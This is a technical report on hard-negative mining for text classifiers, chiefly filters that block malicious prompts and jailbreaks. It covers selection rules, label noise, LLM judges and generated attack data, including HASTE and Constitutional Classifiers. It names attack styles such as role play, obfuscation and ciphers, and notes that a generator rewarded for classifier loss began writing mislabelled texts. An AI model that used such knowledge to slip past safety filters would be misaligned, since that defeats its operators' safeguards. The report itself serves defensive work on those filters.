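# Hard-negative mining for adversarial training data in text classifiers

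## What is hard-negative mining, and what does "negative" mean?

Hard-negative mining is a method of training a classifier on its own mistakes. A developer trains the classifier, runs it on a large collection of examples with known answers, picks out the ones it gets badly wrong, adds them to the training data and trains again. The method developed in computer vision, where researchers have used it since at least the mid-1990s to keep face detectors from reporting faces in empty scenery. Developers of text filters have since adopted it because some people write texts to get past a filter. The term has caused some confusion because two papers on the same kind of text filter can use "hard negative" for opposite mistakes.

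### A filter and its two errors

A filter for malicious prompts is one example of a text classifier. A prompt is the text given to a large language model, and a malicious one tries to make the model do something its operator has forbidden, such as revealing private data. The filter checks each prompt before it reaches the model. It is a binary classifier, which means it labels each prompt either malicious or harmless. It computes a score between 0 and 1, roughly an estimate of the probability that the prompt is malicious, and blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold the developer has chosen, such as 0.5.

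Such a filter can err in two ways. A false negative, or wrongly accepted text, is a malicious prompt that scores below the threshold and passes through to the model. A false positive, or wrongly flagged text, is a harmless prompt that the filter blocks because it scores above the threshold. "Positive" refers to the class the filter looks for, as in a medical test, and does not imply approval.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more innocent users, and raising it does the reverse, but changing the threshold does not change the order in which the filter ranks prompts. If an attack scores 0.02 and a harmless question about computer security scores 0.60, every threshold gets at least one of them wrong. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors of malicious prompts, Shire and Kim (2026) found this limit in three detectors they had trained. They measured detection by F1, the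 harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked prompts that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious prompts that the detector blocks). They swept the threshold from 0 to 1, and no setting gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on a set of harmless prompts about security-related matters. That set is deliberately harder than everyday traffic, so the rates do not apply to a live filter.

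To change the ranking, the developer has to change the scores, and that means more training. Training needs a measure of how wrong each answer is, called the loss. The usual one for classifiers is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here p is the score, and y is 1 for a malicious prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. A malicious prompt with a score of 0.98 has a loss of 0.02. At a score of 0.45 the loss is 0.80, and at 0.02 it is 3.91, nearly two hundred times the loss at 0.98. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training set. A confident error therefore has a strong effect on the parameters, but only if someone has collected that prompt and added it to the training set.

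### Why random samples miss the errors

When a class is rare, labeling a random sample of incoming texts to find the filter's errors may turn up no examples of the class. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave the example of a category that covers 1 text in 1,000 and a budget of 500 labels. A random sample of 500 texts has about a 61% chance of containing no member of that category.

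Harmful text in real traffic can be more common than that, though still rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, reports that 3.4% of randomly sampled production texts had at least one undesired label. Suppose a filter already catches 95% of such texts. The ones it wrongly accepts make up 0.17% of traffic, so finding one takes about 590 randomly sampled labels, and finding a hundred takes nearly 59,000. If the filter improves to 99%, finding a hundred takes about 294,000. Random sampling therefore needs more labels per error as the classifier improves, and most of those labels go to texts whose loss is already close to zero.

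Using the classifier to help choose which texts to label can raise the share that belong to the rare class. In the OpenAI experiment, the developers started with 6,000 labelled examples, had the current model score 500,000 production texts, and used those scores to choose which texts to label next. About 40% of the chosen texts turned out to be undesired content. This is evidence that a classifier can help find the rare class, but only indirect evidence that it can help find the undesired texts it misses, because the 40% is the share of texts that were undesired, not the share the model misclassified.

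### From face detection to text

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, faced a similar imbalance in images. Their detector slid a small window across a picture and classified each patch of 19 by 19 pixels as face or non-face. The faces they could simply collect. The trouble with non-faces was that there were far too many of them, since almost any square of any picture qualifies. Their answer was a loop they called a "boot-strap" strategy:

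1. Start with a small set of non-face patches.
2. Train the network on the current examples.
3. Run the detector on random images and collect every patch that it mistakes for a face. Add these patches to the training data as non-faces.
4. Go back to step 2.

They ended up with 4,150 faces and 43,166 non-faces, and the detector found 96.3% of the faces in a set of 301 mugshots, with 3 false detections. It is unclear how much the mining loop contributed to this result, because their comparisons varied the network, the distance measure and the reference patterns but always included mining. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of mining more directly in *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples*. They trained the same network with and without mined examples, and the version trained with them did clearly better on a standard face benchmark.

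Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, credit Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues with proving that, for a support vector machine (SVM), mining produces the same classifier as training on the entire dataset. An SVM separates two classes by a boundary with a margin on either side, and its loss is zero for every example on the correct side and outside the margin. The procedure trains the SVM to convergence on a small working set, drops examples that have become easy, and adds examples from the full dataset that violate the margin. It repeats these steps until no violators remain outside the working set. Every example outside the set then has zero loss, so adding those examples back would not move the boundary. The procedure always stops, because the lowest achievable loss on the working set rises with every pass, so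 no working set repeats, and a finite dataset has only finitely many subsets.

None of this carries over to a neural filter for malicious prompts. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so easy examples always contribute a little to the loss, and a neural network's loss can have many minima where the SVM's has one. No finite dataset contains every prompt an attacker could write, either. For classifiers other than SVMs, Shrivastava and colleagues describe a simpler routine. The developer trains the model to convergence, collects false positives from a larger dataset, adds them to the training set and trains again. They note that practitioners usually do this only once, and the routine has no convergence proof.

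Shrivastava and colleagues shortened the loop to a single training step. A neural network learns from small batches, and keeping a large network frozen while it scans hundreds of images for errors wastes a lot of time. They instead freeze the network for only one batch, compute the loss on all of the roughly 4,000 candidate regions in two images, discard near-duplicates, and update the network on the 128 regions with the highest loss. With one of their two networks, this raised mean average precision, the usual accuracy score in object detection, by 2.4 points over a hand-made rule for choosing background regions.

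Research on text classifiers developed differently because labels were scarce. Any face a detector reports in a picture without faces is an error, but a news story has no label until someone reads it. Lewis and Gale therefore used uncertainty sampling, in which a person labels the texts the classifier is least sure of, those with scores closest to 0.5, before the next training run. In a simulation on newswire titles, they began with 3 examples of a category and added 996 more, four at a time. In 6 of 10 categories, the resulting classifier beat one trained on all 319,463 titles. Lewis and Gale took this as a sign that their training method made poor use of large datasets, but uncertainty sampling still needed far fewer examples than random sampling, which usually took 100,000 or more to reach the same quality.

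Uncertainty sampling misses confident errors, which matters a lot for a filter under attack. A malicious prompt with a score of 0.02 does not look uncertain, so it never reaches a human reader. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* calls such errors "unknown unknowns". In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost offered crowd workers money for each one they found. Later researchers developed dynamic adversarial data collection, in which people write examples to fool a model and the researchers retrain it after every round. Wallace, Williams and colleagues study this method in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021).

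A machine can also write the texts. Lewis and Gale considered this in 1994 but decided against it because an artificial text would probably make no sense to the person labeling it. Language models can now write text that people understand. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for detectors of malicious prompts. The system, HASTE, uses a language model to write new attacks and feeds those that the detector misses into the next round of writing.

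### Which class is the negative one?

In object detection, the object is the positive class and everything else is negative, so a hard negative is a piece of background that the detector mistakes for an object, which is a false positive. In *Detecting Mammals in UAV Images*, Kellenberger, Marcos and Tuia (2018) searched drone photographs of a Namibian reserve for large animals. Their hard negatives included dead tree trunks, which look much like hoofed animals from above, and the shadows of dirt mounds, which can look like ostriches.

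Chen and colleagues use the term the other way round. In HASTE, a hard negative is a malicious prompt that the detector classifies as benign (a false negative). The prompt belongs to the positive class, and "negative" refers to the detector's wrong prediction. A harmless prompt that the detector blocks is a "hard positive".

Other papers on the same kind of detector stay closer to the older sense. Shire and Kim use "hard negatives" to mean harmless prompts with features typical of attacks. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, describe "benign hard negatives", such as an innocent message that contains suspicious wording. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, add "matched negatives" to their training data, including harmless text in the format of an attack.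 *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-malicious prompts" and gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Even this usage differs slightly from the one in object detection, because these prompts are named for their resemblance to attacks, whether or not anyone has checked that a particular detector gets them wrong.

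| Context | What the example really is | What the classifier takes it for | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Background | An object | False positive |
| Mining for missed attacks | A malicious prompt | A harmless prompt | False negative |
| Work on excessive blocking | A harmless prompt that resembles an attack | A malicious prompt, if it errs | False positive |

Confusing the two meanings of "hard negative" leads to wrong conclusions, because training on missed attacks raises a detector's scores for similar texts, while training on harmless look-alikes lowers them. Hashmi and colleagues trained a simple detector on two collections of attack data, and it wrongly flagged 65.2% of a test set of harmless prompts with suspicious wording. After they added prompts of that type to the training data, the rate fell to 0.6%, but F1 on one of their attack benchmarks also fell,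 from 0.770 to 0.730. Anyone who reads "hard negative" in the HASTE sense would mistake this result for evidence that mining helps a detector catch more attacks.

Shrivastava and colleagues avoided the problem by using the term hard *example* mining, because their method draws on every class. "Hard negative" is now common in work on malicious prompts. In this report, it means an example that the classifier gets wrong with confidence. As in HASTE, the error is a wrongly accepted text unless stated otherwise. This definition is slightly stricter than HASTE's, which counts any misclassified malicious prompt. With a threshold of 0.5, a malicious prompt that scores 0.49 is misclassified, but not confidently enough to count as a hard negative here.

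### Active learning and adversarial filtering

In active learning, the learning algorithm selects the examples that people then label. Uncertainty sampling is one such method. Lewis and Gale noted that it resembles training on misclassified examples, except that without labels the classifier has to estimate where its errors are. Mining starts from texts with known labels, so the developer can compare each score with its label and take the worst cases. The two methods can rank the same texts in opposite order. In a pool of known attacks, mining picks the prompt with a score of 0.02 first, and uncertainty sampling picks it last. Mining is especially dependent on correct labels, because a harmless text mislabelled as malicious looks the same as a confident error.

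Adversarial filtering shrinks an existing dataset. A developer trains a model on one part of the data, has it classify the rest, removes the examples it easily gets right, and repeats this with different splits until mostly difficult examples remain. Mining adds the examples it finds to the seed data, the labelled texts available at the start, and keeps the easy ones. The SVM procedure also drops easy examples, but it returns to the full dataset on every pass and can pick them up again. Filtering removes them permanently, so a classifier trained only on the remaining data may see very few ordinary malicious prompts.

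## How is a round of mining carried out, and which errors should it pick?

Much of the work in a round of mining is routine. Its success depends mainly on which errors the developer trains on and whether they are labeled correctly. The errors that look most instructive are also the most likely to be mislabeled.

### The steps of a round

Before the first round, the developer sets aside a held-out test, a set of labelled texts that stays out of all mining, generation and training. Each round then has nine steps:

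1. Assemble a candidate pool. It can contain logged traffic, published collections of attacks, or new texts by people or language models.
2. Establish each candidate's label independently of the classifier. A person can read the text, or a separate model can judge it. The classifier's own verdict is no use here, because every error would then count as a correct answer.
3. Score every candidate with the current classifier.
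4. Compare scores with labels and select errors. For a filter that misses attacks, these are texts labelled malicious that have low scores.
5. Remove near-duplicates, both among the selected texts and between them and the held-out test.
6. Add the remaining texts to the training data, correcting for the change in class balance if necessary.
7. Retrain the classifier.
8. Reset the threshold on a validation set, which is a separate set of labelled texts for tuning.
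9. Measure the new classifier on the held-out test.

HASTE follows most of this procedure. Chen and colleagues collected about 4,500 malicious prompts, removed duplicates and set 1,000 aside before generating any new ones. They gave the other 3,500 to GPT-4o as examples, and it wrote 500 new prompts per run. To label each new prompt, they sent it to a target model, also GPT-4o, and had a separate model, JailJudge, rate the prompt and response from 1 to 10 for maliciousness. They did not use the detector they were trying to improve for labelling. They then added an equal number of harmless prompts from a collection of about 40,000. HASTE retrains its detector only after the fifth and tenth passes, so most passes mine a frozen classifier, one unchanged since the previous pass.

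Near-duplicates are a particular problem when a language model writes the candidates, because variations on one successful attack tend to share most of their wording. If a hundred of them enter the training data, that attack counts a hundred times in the average loss. Near-duplicates of texts in the held-out test are worse, since they raise the test score without making the classifier better on new attacks. A common way to remove near-duplicates is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and drop texts whose embeddings are almost identical.

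It is easy to forget to reset the threshold after further training. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) further trained a small safety classifier on 10,000 texts from a generator they had tuned on hard examples. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of prompts from real users, F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, rose from 0.74 to 0.78. The classifier ranked the texts better but made worse decisions about which to block. A threshold that no longer suited the new scores would produce this pattern, although they did not test that explanation.

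### Why errors teach more than correct answers

A classifier does not compute its score directly. It first computes an unbounded number called the logit, z, and then converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a malicious prompt (y = 1), the cross-entropy loss is −log p, which equals log(1 + e^(−z)). Its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − p), or p − 1. The same calculation for a harmless prompt (y = 0) gives p, so one expression covers both cases:

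$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y$$

The size of this gradient determines how hard a training step pushes the logit, and its sign determines the direction. A malicious prompt with a score of 0.02 has a gradient of −0.98, and one with a score of 0.98 has a gradient of −0.02, so the missed prompt pushes the logit 49 times as hard. The effect on any one parameter also depends on how strongly the logit responds to that parameter, so the ratio will not be exactly 49 for every parameter.

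The difference in gradient size between easy and hard examples matters because easy examples are so numerous. In a training set with 10,000 malicious prompts that all score 0.98, the gradients have a combined size of 200. Adding a hundred missed attacks that score 0.02 adds 98, so 1% more prompts increases the total by about half.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2015) found the same imbalance with images in *Fine-grained Categorization and Dataset Bootstrapping using Deep Metric Learning*. They trained a network to tell 620 kinds of flower apart using triplets of images: a reference flower, another of the same kind and one of a different kind. The loss is zero once the network places the different flower further from the reference than the matching one, by a set margin. Many randomly chosen triplets already had zero loss, so processing them took time without improving the network. Cui and colleagues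 therefore trained only on triplets with a loss above zero.

The size of the gradient is a good reason to train on errors but a weak reason to train on the *worst* errors, because it can never exceed 1. A missed attack with a score of 0.40 has a gradient of 0.60, one with a score of 0.02 has a gradient of 0.98, and one with a score of 0.0002 has a gradient of 0.9998. The gradient is thirty times larger for moderate errors than for correct answers, but it less than doubles from moderate errors to extreme ones. The losses for the same three prompts are 0.92, 3.91 and 8.52, so ranking candidates by loss overstates the extreme cases' value for training. A developer who distrusts those cases can leave them out without losing much training signal.

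### Which errors to select

The simplest rule is to take the k errors with the highest loss, which limits the amount of new data. Kellenberger and colleagues used a version of this rule to find animals in aerial photographs. After 80 passes through the training data, they began selecting the four most confident false alarms among the 1,024 locations in each image patch. Each of these got half the weight of an animal and 40 times the weight of ordinary background. They did not set the weight higher because they feared that the network would lose its ability to recognize animals.

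A fixed k does not depend on how many errors the classifier makes. If there are fewer than k errors, the rule also selects examples the classifier got right, which wastes some effort but does little harm. If the pool contains k mislabeled examples, they can take up most of the selection.

A round can instead take every error past some cutoff, so that the number of mined texts falls as the classifier improves. HASTE does this with the classification threshold as the cutoff. The best cutoff has to be found by experiment, and the most careful search for one used images. In *Fine-Grained Hard Negative Mining*, Lafarge and Koelzer (2023) trained networks to find dividing cells in microscope images of tissue. Their hard negatives were false alarms. They trained a first network on all the examples, ranked the patches without a dividing cell by score, kept those above a cutoff and trained again.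 They repeated this with different cutoffs, running each experiment three times.

The best setting kept 121,738 hard negatives, about 16 for every dividing cell in the training set. Average precision on the validation set rose from 0.760 to 0.826, even though the selected images contained only 19.6% of the available pixels. This supports tuning the number of mined examples instead of guessing it, but the best number here doesn't indicate the best number for a text filter. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Lafarge and Koelzer measured it on the same validation set they used to choose the cutoff. Their final system had an F1 of 0.791 on that set and 0.696 on the final test, though the test was also harder because its images came from ten unfamiliar domains.

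A cutoff treats an error just past it as fully relevant and an example just short of it as irrelevant. *Sequential Hard Mining* (Lafarge and Koelzer, 2025) uses sampling rates instead. After each round, misclassified examples become more likely to appear in the next round of training and correctly classified ones less likely. Validation F1 was 0.561 in the first round, which sampled the classes evenly, then 0.813 and 0.818 in the next two. No example leaves the training set, so mislabelled ones keep counting as errors and are sampled more often from round to round.

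#### Moderately hard examples

Several researchers avoid the hardest cases. Face recognition researchers call the remaining ones "semi-hard". Cui and colleagues decided against training only on the triplets with the greatest loss, because their data contained noise and trying to fit it ruined the overall result. Ilin and colleagues discarded the 20% of training texts with the highest loss, and from the rest kept those with above-average loss, which they called "hard but learnable". They chose 20% as a rule of thumb, and used the selected texts to tune their generator, not to train the classifier directly.

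*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar rule to the language model itself instead of a filter. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each attack prompt and kept only the prompts for which some, but not all, of the responses were harmful. They did this partly because they needed at least one safe response to each prompt as a training target.

The best evidence from text comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. They trained a language model on several datasets and recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct answer after every pass through the data. An example's *confidence* is the mean of these probabilities, and its *variability* is their standard deviation. Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", because the model gets them wrong throughout training. Examples with high variability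 are "ambiguous", which is close to what a miner would call moderately hard.

Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained new models on a third of the data, chosen in different ways. The table shows accuracy on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense, and on a separate test of the same skill.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
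| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

In Swayamdipta and colleagues' tests on WinoGrande, training on either ambiguous examples or the hardest ones clearly beat training on a random sample. Ambiguous examples did slightly better than the hardest ones, by about as much as results vary between training runs. They also did better on most of the other tests, so moderately hard examples are probably a slightly better choice. However, a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones fixed the problem, which is a good reason to keep the seed data in the training set during mining.

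#### Spreading the selection

Any of these rules can pick a hundred errors of the same kind. To prevent this, a developer can group the errors by attack type or by clustering their embeddings, then take a few from each group. HASTE spreads its 500 prompts over four attack classes: role play, manipulation of the model's objective, obfuscation, and everything else.

Choosing varied examples does not guarantee that they are worth learning from. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. One of them, core-set selection, picks examples that differ as much as possible from those already in the training set. Across five models and four datasets, the eight methods mostly did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse.

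Karamcheti and colleagues traced the failure to what they call collective outliers, groups of examples that the model cannot learn, such as questions that require reading text in the picture or using outside knowledge. In one of the main datasets, examples with low confidence and low variability made up 25–30% of the pool. Uncertainty-based methods chose them because the model's predictions were uncertain, and core-set selection chose them because they were unlike the other examples. After half the pool, mostly outliers, was removed, active learning needed only a third to a half as many examples as random selection. Removing less of the pool gave a smaller benefit.

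A filter for malicious prompts could misclassify attacks written in a cipher that its network cannot decode. Retraining would not fix these errors, so mining would find the same kind of attack in every round. Limiting the number of texts taken from each cluster of similar errors keeps these attacks from filling the round. If a cluster's errors survive retraining, the developer can stop mining it and handle it another way, such as by decoding the text before it reaches the filter.

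None of these studies compares all the rules on a filter for harmful text. A reasonable default is to take every error past the threshold, limit the number from each cluster, and include the most confident errors only after someone has checked their labels.

### Why the most confident errors are often label errors

Suppose that a pool consists of texts labelled malicious, but that a fraction η (eta) of them are really harmless. The classifier misses a fraction m of the genuine attacks. It also passes the mislabelled texts, correctly, because they are harmless. Both groups look like missed attacks to a developer who compares scores with labels. The share of these apparent misses that are really label errors is approximately

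$$\frac{\eta}{\eta + (1-\eta)\,m}$$

With 10,000 texts and a label error rate of 1%, there are 100 mislabelled texts and 9,900 genuine attacks. The number of genuine misses depends on how good the classifier is:

| Miss rate m | Genuine misses | Label errors | Share of apparent misses that are label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.2% | about 20 | 100 | 83% |

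Label quality is the same in every row. As the classifier improves, it makes fewer real mistakes but the number of label errors doesn't change, so label errors make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes. A dataset that is adequate for training a first classifier can therefore be a poor place to mine for the mistakes of a good one.

Selecting the most *confident* errors can further increase the share of label errors. Suppose 90% of the mislabelled texts score below 0.05, as ordinary harmless texts do, but only 20% of the genuine misses do. At a miss rate of 1%, label errors then make up 82% of the apparent misses below 0.05, compared with 50% of all apparent misses. Each label error also affects the classifier about as strongly as a genuine miss, but teaches it to block harmless texts.

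A label error rate of 1% may be optimistic. *Protect* (2025), a system of safety classifiers, used a stronger model to review the existing labels in its training data, and the model changed about 21% of them. Most of the changes were from "failed" to acceptable, and an acceptable text wrongly labeled "failed" looks like a miss when the classifier accepts it. Some of the changes may be wrong, but at a miss rate of 10%, even a 5% label error rate would mean that 34% of apparent misses are label errors.

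Generated texts carry an extra risk because a language model asked for an attack does not always produce one. In HASTE's first batch, 65% of the generated prompts got the judge's lowest score, 1. That 65% can include real attacks, because an obvious attack that GPT-4o refuses also gets a 1. Chen and colleagues give the judge's cutoff as 2 in one part of their paper and 1 in another. If a score of 1 was enough to pass, the judge removed nothing, and some harmless prompts may have entered training as attacks.

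Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the link between low confidence and wrong labels by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande and retraining the model. The flipped examples moved to the low-confidence region. They then built a simple detector of label errors that used only confidence, and ran it on the original data. Two of them relabelled a sample of examples without seeing the original labels or the detector's output. Of the examples the detector had flagged, 67% were mislabelled or too ambiguous to decide, compared with 13% of the rest. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. These percentages apply to examples from the model's training data. A mining round usually scores new texts, on which a model makes more genuine mistakes, so the share of label errors there is probably lower.

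Ilin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward their generator for texts on which the classifier had a high loss, without checking the labels. The generator soon began to write unsafe texts when it was supposed to write safe ones, and vice versa. This raised the loss because the labels were wrong, not because the texts were difficult. F1 on ToxicChat had already fallen to 0.57 after the earlier tuning, and two cycles of this training lowered it to 0.47.

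A model's low confidence in a label does not prove that the label is wrong. Karamcheti and colleagues found that label errors in visual question answering were too rare to explain the number of examples their models could not learn. They read 100 such examples from each of two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group of difficult questions. Discarding all the most confident errors would therefore also discard examples that reveal real weaknesses. Someone has to reread the texts to tell these examples from mislabelled ones.

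### Relabelling, second judges and their costs

The easiest remedy is to check only the errors mining has selected. In the example with a 1% miss rate, this means reading 199 texts instead of 10,000. Cui and colleagues built a similar check into every round. Their classifier predicted a category for each new flower photograph, and people with expert knowledge only had to say whether it was right, which is much easier than choosing among 620 categories. Correctly classified photographs became new training examples, and misclassified ones became hard negatives.

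With larger datasets, developers often use language models for the check. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, did this for retrieval, the task of finding passages that answer a query. Training data for retrieval contain a query, at least one relevant passage and a set of hard negatives, which are similar passages assumed, often without checking, not to answer the query. Thakur and colleagues used a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, to look for hard negatives that were actually relevant, and then used the more expensive GPT-4o to review the flagged cases.

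In MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, GPT-4o confirmed at least one wrong label in 326,301 of 485,823 training examples. That is 67%, although Thakur and colleagues give a maximum of 56% in the text of their paper. In another dataset the share was about 3%. They tried three corrections and measured the resulting retrieval models by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results. The average over 16 datasets was 0.508 without correction, 0.506 when they discarded every affected training example, 0.511 when they removed only the mislabelled passages, and 0.515 when they relabelled those passages as relevant.

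Relabelling has an advantage over removal in retrieval, where a relabelled passage becomes a new example of a good answer, but this advantage probably does not extend to missed attacks. If a harmless text is mislabelled as an attack and the filter scores it 0.02, its gradient is 0.98 under the wrong label and only 0.02 under the right one. The corrected text therefore adds almost nothing to training, and removing it works nearly as well. Correct labels still matter in the held-out test set. If 1% of the texts labelled malicious there are harmless, a classifier that misses 0.2% of attacks would appear to miss about 1.2%.

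The two-stage review saved less money than one might expect. At the prices Thakur and colleagues quote, GPT-4o mini cost 12% as much as GPT-4o, but it flagged about two thirds of the training examples for GPT-4o to review. If both models process about the same amount of text per example, the two-stage review cost roughly 78% as much as sending everything to GPT-4o. If the first judge had flagged only 5%, that figure would have been 17%. The saving therefore depends on label errors being rare and on the first judge flagging few correctly labeled examples.

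A poor judge can leave the data worse than before. Choi, Kim and colleagues (*ARHN*, 2026) repeated the retrieval experiment using freely available models of different sizes as judges. They relabelled a passage as relevant if the judge ranked its answer above that of the original relevant passage, and removed it if it contained a weaker or partial answer. From a baseline of 0.508, the retrieval score rose to 0.521 with the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, but fell to 0.501 with the smallest, Qwen3-8B. The small judge relabelled or removed 70% of the hard negatives, compared with 38% for the large one.

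A judge's agreement with people would not have predicted very well which judges improved the data. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The small judge scored 0.31 and the large one 0.37. Thakur and colleagues got similar values, 0.32 for GPT-4o mini and 0.39 for GPT-4o, but both of their judges improved the data. Retraining on the corrected labels and measuring the result is a safer way to choose a judge.

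A judge can remove most label errors, but the ones it misses make up a larger share of what remains when the classifier's miss rate is lower. For example, suppose a judge catches 90% of label errors but wrongly rejects 10% of genuine attacks. At a miss rate of 1%, it leaves about 10 label errors and 89 genuine misses, which cuts the share of label errors from 50% to 10%. At a miss rate of 0.2%, it leaves 10 label errors and 18 genuine misses, so the share is still 36%.

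Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* used the majority verdict of three safety models with different instructions, to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. If each of three judges is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Real judges are not independent, though, and all three may well miss an attack that the filter misses.

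The most serious drawback of using a second judge when mining missed attacks is that it discards real attacks it fails to recognise. Ilin and colleagues had several language models vote on each text, and removed any text labelled unsafe that the models did not recognise as unsafe. This rule removes many label errors, but also every genuine attack that deceives the judges, and those attacks are some of the best hard negatives in the pool.

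Human review can rescue such texts if the developer keeps the ones reviewers confirm. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a safety filter whose developers had a language model relabel the training data over several rounds of voting. When the votes unanimously contradicted the original label, an expert reviewed the text. The developers accepted the new label if the expert agreed with it and removed the text if not. That is a cautious way to clean a large dataset, but a miner should keep a text in the training data if its original label was "malicious" and the expert stands by that label, because the text is an attack that a capable model repeatedly mistook for harmless.

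## How are adversarial texts generated without mining?

A developer can also get new attacks without searching for the classifier's errors, by altering seed texts or having a language model write new ones. The methods differ mainly in how much information about the classifier the generator uses. A program that swaps words at random uses none, so it could produce the whole training set before the classifier exists. At the other extreme, a developer can train the generator to raise the classifier's loss.

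| Method | Information from the classifier | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits and paraphrases | None | The seed text |
| Generation from a written policy | None, unless developers revise the policy after failures | The category in the prompt |
| Generation from errors | The examples it misclassifies | The misclassified example |
| Imitation of human attacks | Texts that people wrote to fool it | The label given to the generator |
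| Reinforcement learning | Its loss on each generated text | The label in the prompt |
| Gradient-guided edits | The gradient of its loss | The seed text |

### Edits and paraphrases

Easy Data Augmentation (EDA) is a set of rules that replace some words with synonyms and insert, swap or delete others at random. It takes very little compute. Each edited text keeps the original's label, usually without a check, even though deleting a single "not" can reverse the meaning. EDA also adds little variety, because it changes the wording of an attack but not its strategy, such as role-play.

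Paraphrasing with a language model changes more of the wording. Ilin and colleagues produced a million safe and unsafe queries, a fifth of them paraphrases and the rest new. Adding 100,000 of these to the training data raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.49 to 0.59, but adding the full million raised it only to 0.55. On their three other benchmarks, the full million did better than 100,000.

Their best result on ToxicChat, an F1 of 0.77, came from filtering generated texts for realism by keeping only those whose embeddings resembled those of real examples. Training on texts from the generator they had tuned on hard examples gave an F1 of 0.57. The rest of the training data also differed, and the filter used real ToxicChat texts, so the comparison is not clean. Still, realism seems to have mattered at least as much as difficulty.

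### Writing from a policy

A language model can also write texts from a description of what the classifier should block. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) quotes an estimate that 3,000 labelled film-review sentences cost $221 to $300 if people label them and $14.37, or about half a cent each, if GPT-3 generates them. A classifier trained on 6,000 of the generated sentences reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on human-labelled data.

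How varied the generated texts are depends on the prompt. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the texts varied least when the same prompt was repeated, and most when the model first listed 500 topics and each prompt then named one of them.

Varied texts can still contain cues that give away the label. One task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. Of 1,000 questions generated by topic, 230 contained words such as "only" or "few", which often hinted that the answer was no. The classifier trained on these questions had an F1 of 0.19. After a language model rephrased them to sound like web searches, F1 rose to 0.77. The hint words, which Li and colleagues blame for the low score, can't be the whole explanation, because 208 of the rephrased questions still contained them.

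The best-known deployed example comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters are meant to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. The "constitution" is a written list of harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The developers generate the data as follows:

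1. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes queries for each category, then harmful and harmless responses.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Automatic transformations translate, paraphrase and disguise the texts, alone and in combination.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks based on the harmful queries.
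5. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless texts.

Each generated text gets its label from its category. Removing refusals corrects one common mismatch between label and text, since a refusal is not harmful even if the prompt asked for harmful text. The written list of harmless categories is meant to limit wrongly flagged texts.

On a test that included jailbreak techniques absent from the training data, the model blocked 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds using their jailbreak dataset. Detection generally improved with more training data and more kinds of transformation. The process did involve some feedback, since the developers adapted the classifiers when they noticed weaknesses.

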